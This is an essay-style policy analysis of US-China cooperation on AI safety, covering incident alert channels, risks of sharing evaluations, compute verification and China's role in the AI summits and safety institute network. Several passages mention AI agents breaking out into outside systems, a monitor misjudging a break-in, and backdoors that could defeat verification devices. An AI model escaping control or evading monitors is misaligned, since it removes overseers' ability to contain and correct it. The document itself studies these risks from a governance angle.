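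The two governments also have to decide when to alert each other, and the break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the difficulty. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company and the rule had required an alert only once the source was certain, Beijing would have spent those four days not knowing who was responsible. Under a rule that required an alert at the first suspicion, Washington would have had to report a possible American attack before OpenAI had confirmed it. Governments dislike making such reports, and many of the reports would turn out to be wrong.

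The published texts do not require the recipient of an alert to reply, the sender to switch off the system, or either side to refrain from retaliating while engineers investigate. They also do not require companies to inform their own government, and without that information the government has nothing to pass on. Even a company required to report can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, so no channel between Washington and Beijing could have carried a warning about it during that time.

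## Which AI safety work rivals can share

An alert line between Washington and Beijing needs a form for the alerts, with agreed questions and an agreed definition of "incident". Writing that form would be a small joint technical project. Scientists and think tanks have proposed much bigger ones, from common tests of dangerous abilities to devices that let each country check what the other's data centres are doing. People call all of this AI safety work, but some of it would give a rival almost nothing new, while some would give it weapons knowledge or a quicker way to build stronger models.

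Academics already cooperate more than their governments, which have more to lose. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 researchers in China overtook those in Britain as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign author.

### What a government could lose

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks. One is that joint safety research may make AI more capable everywhere, a loss for a country that hoped to keep such gains to itself. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they liked. This makes models better behaved and also more useful.

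Cooperation may also help the rival specifically, through the results or through access to people and equipment. It may expose secrets outside AI. Two countries estimating how badly an AI-run cyberattack could damage a power grid would need to know the grid's weak points, which few governments would show a rival. Finally, a partner may act in bad faith, for instance by planting a backdoor in software that both sides use.

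The researchers then ask how far each risk applies to four areas of work. Verification, as they use the word, includes any method of checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are written procedures and good practice. Infrastructure covers shared software and computing power. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

| | Stronger AI everywhere | Help for the rival in particular | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
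|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Unlikely in most cases | Small, if both sides already know what is being checked | Possible, such as chip designs or data-centre security | A hidden flaw that lets a cheat pass |
| **Protocols** | Unlikely | Minimal | Little, if drafters avoid sensitive subjects | None directly, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| **Infrastructure** | Possible, though the addition may be small | Possible, but partners could notice | Depends on what it is built from | Backdoors, or misuse of shared computers |
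| **Evaluations** | Indirect, when developers chase scores | Real, for techniques that draw out a model's best performance | Real, for cyber and weapons tests | Low for shared question sets, higher for joint testing |

Rivals can share work on verification because it confirms or refutes a claim that somebody has already made. Checking a company's statement that it trained its model on a particular dataset is a much narrower task than an open-ended search for what data it used, and the two sides can agree beforehand on what the checker may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols are also suitable for shared work because they record what all the parties already know.

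Both carry some risk. An inspector who comes to count chips also sees the site's locks and cameras, and a partner that helps design a verification device could build in a way to fool it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. They rank the areas by reasoning about each one, without counting what past projects leaked, and they leave the benefits for others to assess. That omission matters for protocols, where a code of good practice may be safe to share because it has no effect on what anyone does.

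### An incident form and a biological weapons test

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed alert line for AI incidents that threaten national security. Suppose the sender used a standard form to report when they noticed the incident, what type of system was involved, whether any person had directed it, which outside computers it entered and whether it is still running. Sharing the blank form wouldn't help anyone build a stronger model, so it would neither advance AI generally nor help the rival catch up. The form contains no secrets, and because it isn't software, it can't contain a backdoor. The main drawback is an argument over what counts as an incident, because Washington might want to include the large-scale copying of its models and Beijing would not.

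A completed form reveals more than a blank one. If OpenAI had used the form to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, a full account of how its agents got out would have shown a rival where OpenAI's defences were weak. But the recipient of an alert mainly needs to know which of its own servers to check. The drafters can therefore limit in advance what each side reveals by leaving out questions that a victim doesn't need answered.

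Suppose an American laboratory offers to share its test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The test consists of questions, expert answers, a scoring scale and instructions for getting the model to perform at its best. The questions show which steps specialists consider hardest, and some of the answers may themselves be dangerous. The instructions can improve any model's performance, including on tasks unrelated to weapons. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and developers have since built the phrase into some reasoning models. A government that wants such a weapon could use the scoring scale to measure its progress. If the two countries run the test together, each may need privileged access to the other's model. All four risks are present, and at least two are serious.

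Governments could share risk thresholds without sharing the tests themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by more than 100 contributors, treats these thresholds as information that competitors may want to share. Washington and Beijing could agree, for example, that a developer must hold back any model that substantially helps a novice make a pathogen, while each keeps its own test questions secret. But a claim that a model passed would then mean little to a government that can't see the test. Early experiments suggest that a secure computing environment could run a test without revealing its contents, which would make the problem one of verification again.

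### What the two countries' documents have in common

Rivals need to be worried about the same things before they share anything. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common worries in documents written for each country's domestic audience. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. They left out international declarations, which governments write for foreign audiences. Researchers who could read both languages marked 430 passages by the risk or type of rule each one discussed. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and discussed where their judgments differed.

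| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Users not told enough about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
| **Moderate** | Systems that fail in new conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
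| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong agreement between the Chinese and American texts is about ordinary product quality, which doesn't require a summit. On loss of control, the researchers found only some concern in the Chinese texts about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, and far more discussion in the American ones. Even where both countries mention the same danger, they may mean different things by it. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Under President Biden's executive order on AI, the question was how much a model would add to what a weapons-maker could already find on the internet. If an official proposed "chemical risk" as a shared topic, one country might send censors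 and the other weapons experts, and the mismatch might not be noticed until talks had begun.

The comparison is also out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive branch documents, many of them from Biden's order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's officials avoid the word "safety". Chinese official writing has since moved toward discussing loss of control, at least in the Qiushi essay of November 2026, which warns about models escaping human constraints. A new count might well find more Chinese text on the subject and less American text.

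### What negotiators think would work

Kimmel asked 13 people with experience of talking to China about some of these topics. Seven were former American officials who had joined government dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments. Each person rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make real progress, and on value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

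Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but they disagreed about whether it was feasible. The former officials rated only two topics above the midpoint for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the two presidents had already reached some agreement in Lima, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the top topics were AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, biosecurity controls on models, dangers from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

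Three of those four are about misuse and the fourth is about nuclear arms, so governments could work through the whole list without discussing loss of control or an agent that acts on its own. The list also puts biological weapons near the top, although tests for them are among the riskiest things to share. Officials can still discuss the threat and the safeguards they expect from companies without exchanging test questions. Kimmel envisions something similar, a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information.

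Thirteen respondents are too few to rank 12 topics reliably. If one former official changed a rating from 2 to 4, that group's average would move by almost 0.3. If ratings within each group typically varied by about a point, the two groups' averages on a single topic would have to differ by about 1.2 points, on a scale that spans only four, before chance became an unlikely explanation. A gap in the same direction on nearly every topic is better evidence, but it is weaker than 12 separate results because one pessimistic respondent lowers all 12 scores. Kimmel also found the respondents through professional contacts and referrals, and they included no serving Chinese officials, whose view of what is feasible matters as much as the other side's. The poll does show that people who have sat through failed talks with Beijing can accept the scientists' account of the danger and still doubt the remedy.

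### Experts talking without their governments

Scientists have had more practice at agreeing. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. The best known is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). It met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. In Beijing the participants proposed red lines against developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their makers.

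In Venice they turned to enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists the participants, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University. They asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies, require developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the red lines, and fund independent research on verification. Their statement, which appeared in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggests that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. That would help enforce the standards, but it would also do more harm to countries excluded from writing them.

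Later meetings have included more of the people who build the models. The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026, and its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alongside staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They agreed on the need for tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, clear red lines for abilities that undermine human control, and common reporting of incidents. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety. The comparison makes cooperation on AI look slightly easier than it is, because no government expects a safer airliner to give its rival a military advantage.

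Smaller trips are meant to prepare for talks between officials. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. The three Americans spoke about loss of control at two conferences and in private meetings, and one presented a list of early warning signs, adapted from how intelligence agencies watch for an attack. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks. They name no Chinese counterpart who promised anything, and nobody in a Track II meeting could have made such a promise. Neither government has adopted the red lines from Beijing, nearly three years after the scientists wrote them.

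### What each side could check

An agreement to slow down would cover some things that are much easier to see than others. Chips are physical objects, and a training run, the long computation that produces a model, takes place in a building and leaves traces in its electricity use and network traffic. A research idea is harder to see because it may need only a few machines.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that inspectors could watch declared data centres and follow new chips from the factory. Chip production depends on very few companies: one makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, three make the fast memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the leading processors. Undeclared data centres are harder to find. Satellites can usually spot a site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and its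 cooling plant looks out of place on a building of that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume no concealment, and if a government is hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret ones with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China start by telling each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. This would help each judge how close the other is to something dangerous, but it would also show each where to attack the other's data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check the location of declared chips without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals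 travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are doing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, outlines several ways to find out. Meters that record a data centre's power use can help distinguish training a model from serving customers, because training tends to produce large synchronised peaks. Inspectors can rerun a small sample of the computations and check whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) adds a method that records evidence of the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without requiring either side to trust a chip the other made.

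These methods are still at an early stage. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Software can recognise AI training from power and network data with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to cheat. Tamper-resistant meters inside the chips would need 18 months to four years of development and then about four more years to spread widely, so they would not be in wide use before late 2031. OpenAI wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, more than three years earlier. Some engineers are already building verification equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot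 that reruns computations on a rack of Nvidia chips, and a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its successes. Amodo sells its engineering skills in this field, which is a reason to discount its confidence somewhat.

Research is the hardest thing to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that about half of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method would reliably find every cluster that small. The paper lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors like those in American nuclear power plants, and AI programs that read a company's code and report only violations. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so anyone breaking the rules eventually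 needs a lot of chips, which makes them easier to catch. It also helps inspectors that only some thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier research, though this may not last, since AI systems are taking over more of the work and are much easier to copy and hide than people are.

Imperfect checks would still be useful. In the assurance game, reliable early warning of cheating lowered the confidence needed for restraint from two-thirds to one half. If inspectors give that warning in time with only probability *q*, the threshold is (2 − *q*)/(3 − *q*). At *q* = 0.5 it is 60%, so inspectors who miss half the cheating still achieve 40% of the reduction that reliable warning would.

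But both sides have to trust the equipment, and the American plans are weak on this point. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes testing its checks by enforcing export controls, and IFP recommends tighter chip controls in the same report that recommends discussing verification with Beijing. China would first meet the technology as part of an embargo. The embargo also gives China a reason to build its own chip industry, and once it has one, inspectors can no longer track the world's chips from a handful of friendly factories. If American engineers design the devices alone, Beijing has to trust them not to have built in a backdoor. IFP concedes that Washington's involvement might make other governments trust the technology less. The United States would lose little by letting Chinese engineers help with the design, since verification devices are meant to be understood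 by the other side anyway.

### Whether to give safety research away

Safety research is hard to treat as harmless to share with a rival, because safe systems sell better. The Singapore contributors write that doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to the use of AI agents, so progress on them helps business as much as it protects the public. For example, a Chinese company that learned from an American one how to stop strangers from hijacking its agents would have a better product to sell.

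Sharing safety work can also show a rival which weaknesses to exploit. A description of what a monitoring program misses is useful to anyone who wants to evade it. Some people also want safety talks because of what the other side will inadvertently reveal. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former American officials' view that such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, and may send delegates who say very little.

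*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), however, points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligent AI. For example, a Californian laboratory that knows how to detect a model that deceives its testers could protect its commercial lead by keeping the method from a laboratory in Hangzhou, but this would leave the United States exposed if the Hangzhou laboratory's model escaped. The United States followed similar reasoning in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions.

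The argument fails if the rival responds by taking more risks. Suppose the rival runs 100 powerful systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, so it can expect one failure a year. A shared method cuts each system's chance to 0.6%. If the rival still runs 100 systems, the expected number of failures falls to 0.6. But if the method makes the systems so dependable that the rival runs 200 of them, the number rises to 1.2, and everyone is worse off. Methods that catch deception or shut down a runaway system seem less likely to have this effect than methods that make agents generally more reliable, so they are better candidates for sharing, though nobody has measured the effect for either kind.

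Publishing safety research avoids some of the problems of a joint project. It gives no partner access to a developer's machines, lets the developer choose what to leave out, and reaches developers in countries that neither the United States nor China would invite to take part. A published method can't be withdrawn, and its inventor gets no concession in return. But if the method protects its inventor only when a rival uses it, the inventor remains at risk while holding out for a concession. Companies can also publish a warning without releasing the tool it concerns. Anthropic did this when it disclosed that its new monitor had misjudged the Mythos 5 break-in. A Chinese developer can now check its own monitor for the same fault without having seen Anthropic's.

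## China's place in the AI summits and the network of safety institutes

Nine countries and the European Union compare their testing methods through a network of government AI safety institutes that does not include China. Chinese engineers can read what Western testers publish, but they have no say in how those testers work. Chinese officials did attend the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments first promised to cooperate on frontier AI. Over the next three years China attended some meetings and was absent from others, and it attended one without the host acknowledging its presence.

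### The dispute over the invitation

Britain planned its AI Safety Summit around the gravest risks of frontier AI, and its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted China there. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak argued that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Governments did not yet agree on what the risks were, and he thought they could not work together until they did. In August, the physicist Max Tegmark had warned that if China were excluded, it might feel that the West was "trying to weaponise AI against it" (The National, 2023). In assurance game terms, he thought exclusion would make China less confident that others would hold back.

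Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. Her letter, quoted in LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023), said that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed there. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that she also thought the concerns that led Britain to remove Huawei from its 5G network should have ruled out an invitation. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, thought engagement made Britain look weak. Bob Seely, a Conservative who usually took a hard line on Beijing, disagreed with both. He said that China might find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but that it was a mistake to shut it out before the conversation had started.

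Truss's objection would have been stronger if the summit had been meant to produce a treaty. It was going to produce a statement about risks, which gives signatories very few commitments to break. Seely's worry was harder to dismiss, because the programme also included talks on testing models for dangers to national security. The British organisers dealt with it by splitting the summit in two.

### One summit, two circles

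On 1 November China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The signatories also promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

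Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the opening session that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. The analyst Bill Drexel, whom Henshall (2023) interviewed for *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, took this to refer to the chip controls that Washington had tightened two weeks earlier. The Chinese delegation also wanted developing countries to have a larger role, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Eight low- and middle-income countries had sent officials, but few of their independent experts came. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, point out that the organisers gave guests from outside government a month's notice or less, while British visas took three weeks on average.

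Sunak chaired a smaller meeting on the second day for what his government called "like-minded" representatives. Britain did not list China among them, and Wu did not appear in the handshakes or the group photograph. The next day China's science ministry said he had attended, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Britain would not comment. Its deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Wu was junior to the others present, so diplomatic protocol may partly explain the omissions.

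China agreed with everyone else on the first day that the danger was shared, but on the second day a smaller group made a plan without it to test new models before and after their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, none of them Chinese. The governments intended to work towards common testing methods and, where they could do so safely, to share results with other countries where a model would be used. China did not back the plan, and its ministry declined to say why. Nobody has established whether Britain offered it the chance.

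### Seoul and San Francisco

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in May 2024 and kept the same division. They invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. At the leaders' session, the ten countries and the European Union that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley announced a network "among key partners". The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) says the network might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and create tests together.

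China attended the ministers' meeting the following day but did not join its agreement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out when a model's risks become "severe", for example when it develops ways to evade human oversight. The signatories of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) include India, Indonesia, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, so the agreement was not limited to Western countries. Since China was at the meeting, it probably chose not to sign, but its reasons are not public.

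Comparing the two declarations gives a rough idea of how much including China can weaken an agreement. At Bletchley, China and other governments agreed that frontier AI could be catastrophic. The governments that signed in Seoul, which did not include China, agreed to define thresholds that cover loss of control. The Seoul text might have been weaker if ministers had insisted on unanimity. But they had also had six more months to think, and without the drafts nobody can say how much of the difference was due to China. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, went further than its government by signing a separate set of voluntary commitments under which companies would set their own risk thresholds.

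The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the founding text but did not become separate members, while Kenya became a member without having signed it, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The US Department of Commerce hoped the network would address pressing problems in AI safety and prevent a patchwork of national rules that could hold back innovation.

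In a joint exercise, the members tested how a model performs in several languages. They also announced $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and sexual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents. China missed the chance to influence how the institutes run tests and compare results, methods they will need to agree on before they can test for anything more dangerous. It missed little knowledge about loss of control, because little of the early work concerned that subject.

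### Why China was not a member

DigiChina lists three guesses observers made in private. China may have been too slow to set up an institute, perhaps because of its bureaucracy. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

China had named no official national institute by the time of the San Francisco meeting, as Elmgren and Guest noted in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that week. But their list of places that had one omits Australia, Kenya and South Korea, all founding members of the network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said in its mission statement that it was open to "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. China could have given such a mandate to one of its several state laboratories, so the lack of an institute does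 not fully explain its absence from the network.

The organisers' words support the second guess. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, spoke of coordination with "allies and like-minded partners" when she announced the meeting, according to AFP's *US to host global AI safety summit in San Francisco* (2024). Almost all the members had also taken part in the session at Bletchley that Dowden thought might not suit China. Still, there is no public record that China asked to join or was turned down, and some Chinese experts attended part of the San Francisco meeting as individuals.

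China's absence from the network since then is harder to interpret. China announced a counterpart institute in February 2025 and did not join, but India had announced one a month earlier and isn't a member either. The network had the same ten members in 2026 as in 2024, so China may still be outside partly because the network has stopped admitting anyone.

### Paris, a new name and Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States and Britain did not. The statement dealt mainly with making AI inclusive and sustainable, and had little to do with keeping AI under control. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, objected to the emphasis on safety, telling the summit that "hand-wringing" about safety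 would not win the future of AI.

China had thus endorsed two general statements, at Bletchley and in Paris, but not the plan for testing models or the agreement on severe risks. This could be because China likes to take part but avoids commitments, or because its hosts, at least at Bletchley, showed it only the general texts. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, both China and the United States endorsed the closing declaration, which was also non-binding.

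In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) describes the change as a new focus on testing methods. The United States had renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) six months earlier.

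NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, has a page about the network that mentions the need to "counter authoritarian influence". An American official who took that aim seriously would find it hard to propose China as a member, even though a network for measurement might seem easier for China to join than one that sets safety policy.

In 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice. It explains how to choose a test, draw out a model's best performance, record what happened and make results comparable, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members published the guide, so Chinese testers can follow it even though they did not help write it.

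### A counterpart built for talks abroad

China presented its own institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the Paris summit. It is a coalition of eight existing bodies, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research centres with ties to the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, is the fullest account of it and draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents.

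They conclude that the association exists mainly to represent China in talks abroad, though it also advises the government. Domestic politics explains much of this. In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become the national institute, and some put up websites. A coalition let the government avoid choosing between them. It also left undecided who, if anyone, would regulate frontier AI. China's leaders wanted companies to develop and spread the technology quickly, and an institute with the power to hold back a model could have slowed them down.

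The association does not test models or make rules for Chinese developers. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security.

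Some member bodies run tests, including checks on whether a model will explain how to make dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge. The association's formal status is also unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced the association in Paris, says it has government support but hasn't said which department supports it.

At the launch, the association proposed that governments and scientists agree on warning thresholds for AI systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Nine months earlier in Seoul, the Chinese government had not signed an agreement to work on very similar thresholds. Either Beijing had changed its view since then, or it was content to let academics propose commitments it would not make itself. The association's proposal also made the United Nations the central forum, as Beijing usually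 prefers, with the institutes sharing methods alongside it.

### A report that Chinese scientists helped to oversee

China has had a more regular place in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Sunak proposed the report before the Bletchley summit, modeled on the United Nations' climate panel, and wanted the countries attending to nominate its experts. Yoshua Bengio led the work, which produced an interim version for the Seoul summit and the first full edition in January 2025.

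Three leading Chinese scientists had oversight roles in that edition, according to Singer and colleagues. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. A second edition followed in early 2026.

The other governments gave up little by admitting Chinese experts to this work. The writers review evidence and don't make rules, so a Chinese adviser gained no veto over policy and no access to anyone's secret tests. The benefit may be larger. The governments that founded the institutes' network said in Seoul that they would use such assessments to guide their policies, which gives Chinese scientists a small influence on decisions made in meetings they can't attend. Scholars in Beijing also use the report. Xiao, for example, borrowed its categories of risk, and shared categories make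 misunderstandings in a negotiation less likely.

### Influence at home, or a seat abroad

Singer and colleagues think that China's inclusion at Bletchley and in similar forums helped make AI safety a legitimate concern in Chinese policy, though one still ranked below economic growth. Much of what followed fits this view. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version of the commitments that developers had made in Seoul. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. According to the official summary, AI poses "unprecedented risks" and requires monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans.

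But some of the concern was older than the summit. The science ministry had said in a 2021 document that people must always keep control of AI, and Chinese scientists had signed a public warning about extinction from AI six months before Bletchley. News of the British and American institutes would have reached Beijing whether or not Wu was at their launch. The people who built the association also have reason to credit the international meetings they attended, which weakens any history that relies on interviews with them.

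China's exclusion from the network of safety institutes may also have encouraged it to create the Chinese association. A country that wants to join such a network has a reason to set up a similar body, and the association introduced itself in Paris as China's equivalent of a safety institute. If that was the motive, being left out of the San Francisco meeting contributed more to the association's creation than attending the Bletchley summit did.

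The other reading is that Beijing mainly wanted a place in the discussions, which Singer and colleagues themselves think is the most likely reason for the government's support. Drexel suggested in 2023 that safety talks might also suit Beijing because they would give its own developers time to catch up. Both readings can be true of different people. Yao and Xue Lan may fear losing control of AI, while the officials who approved their association may want China to be present wherever others discuss the rules. The important question for foreign governments is which group has more influence over Chinese companies.

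| Evidence to look for | If the advocates gained influence | If Beijing mainly wanted a seat | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests for loss of control** | The government requires them of Chinese developers | Experts discuss them with foreigners | Singer and colleagues found no such requirement by mid-2025 |
| **The association's resources** | It gains staff, money and duties at home | It stays a coalition that hosts meetings | It had no visible budget in 2025 and was hosting meetings in 2026 |
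| **Warnings meant for Chinese readers** | They become frequent and specific | They appear mainly in English | The 2025 Politburo summary and the November 2026 *Qiushi* essay both contain warnings |
| **Years without network membership** | Safety work continues at home | Interest fades or moves to another forum | The association is still active, and Beijing also promotes its own World AI Cooperation Organization |

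The association's lack of staff is weaker evidence than it looks for the second reading, that Beijing only wanted a seat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing had a 90% chance of creating a body with so little staff if it only wanted a seat, and a 60% chance if the advocates had real influence, because ministries that care about growth would have opposed anything stronger. Someone who first thought the two readings equally likely should then raise the chance that Beijing only wanted a seat from 50% to just 60%.

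A rule that burdened Chinese companies would be much better evidence, because a government that only wanted a seat at the summits would have little reason to impose one. If Beijing required companies to test models for loss of control and delay any that failed, the advocates could make a strong case that they had changed policy. Crediting Bletchley in particular would also require internal documents showing that officials used what they learned there, or signs that the experts who attended gained better access to leaders than similar experts who did not.

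China's public signals were mixed in late 2026. When Amodei called in September for a coordinated slowdown, Beijing's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Two months later, the *Qiushi* essay warned about models escaping human control. Neither statement is a rule for companies, but the essay is the better guide to what party officials are learning, because the ministry was answering an American executive and may have suspected a trick.

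### Contact without membership

Contact between Chinese testers and the network's governments has grown slightly since 2024, mostly outside the network. On 18 July 2026 the Chinese association held a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on testing frontier AI. More than 70 people attended, including members of British, American, Singaporean and South Korean delegations to the city's annual AI conference, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards. Yao said the three main dangers were losing control of AI during long tasks, misuse, and harm to people's ability to think.

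All four countries belong to the network, but the organisers did not say whether any of the visitors worked for a safety institute. There appears to be no public report of the Chinese association taking part in any of the network's joint tests. By mid-2025 the British institute had approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore had worked with BAAI on finding weaknesses in AI systems. This would be harder for CAISI, because the US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. The list is meant to deny them technology, but it can also discourage American officials from working with an association that includes BAAI.

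Full membership for China would be risky if the institutes shared everything, including their tests of whether AI models can help someone make biological weapons, but they don't need to share everything. Canada's institute argues that testers should publish their aims and methods while withholding sensitive questions and tricks for defeating safeguards. The network could apply the same rule at its meetings. Before the network first met, IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* considered China's possible inclusion and also discussed tiered membership. With tiers, China could help write the guides to good practice without taking part in weapons-related work.

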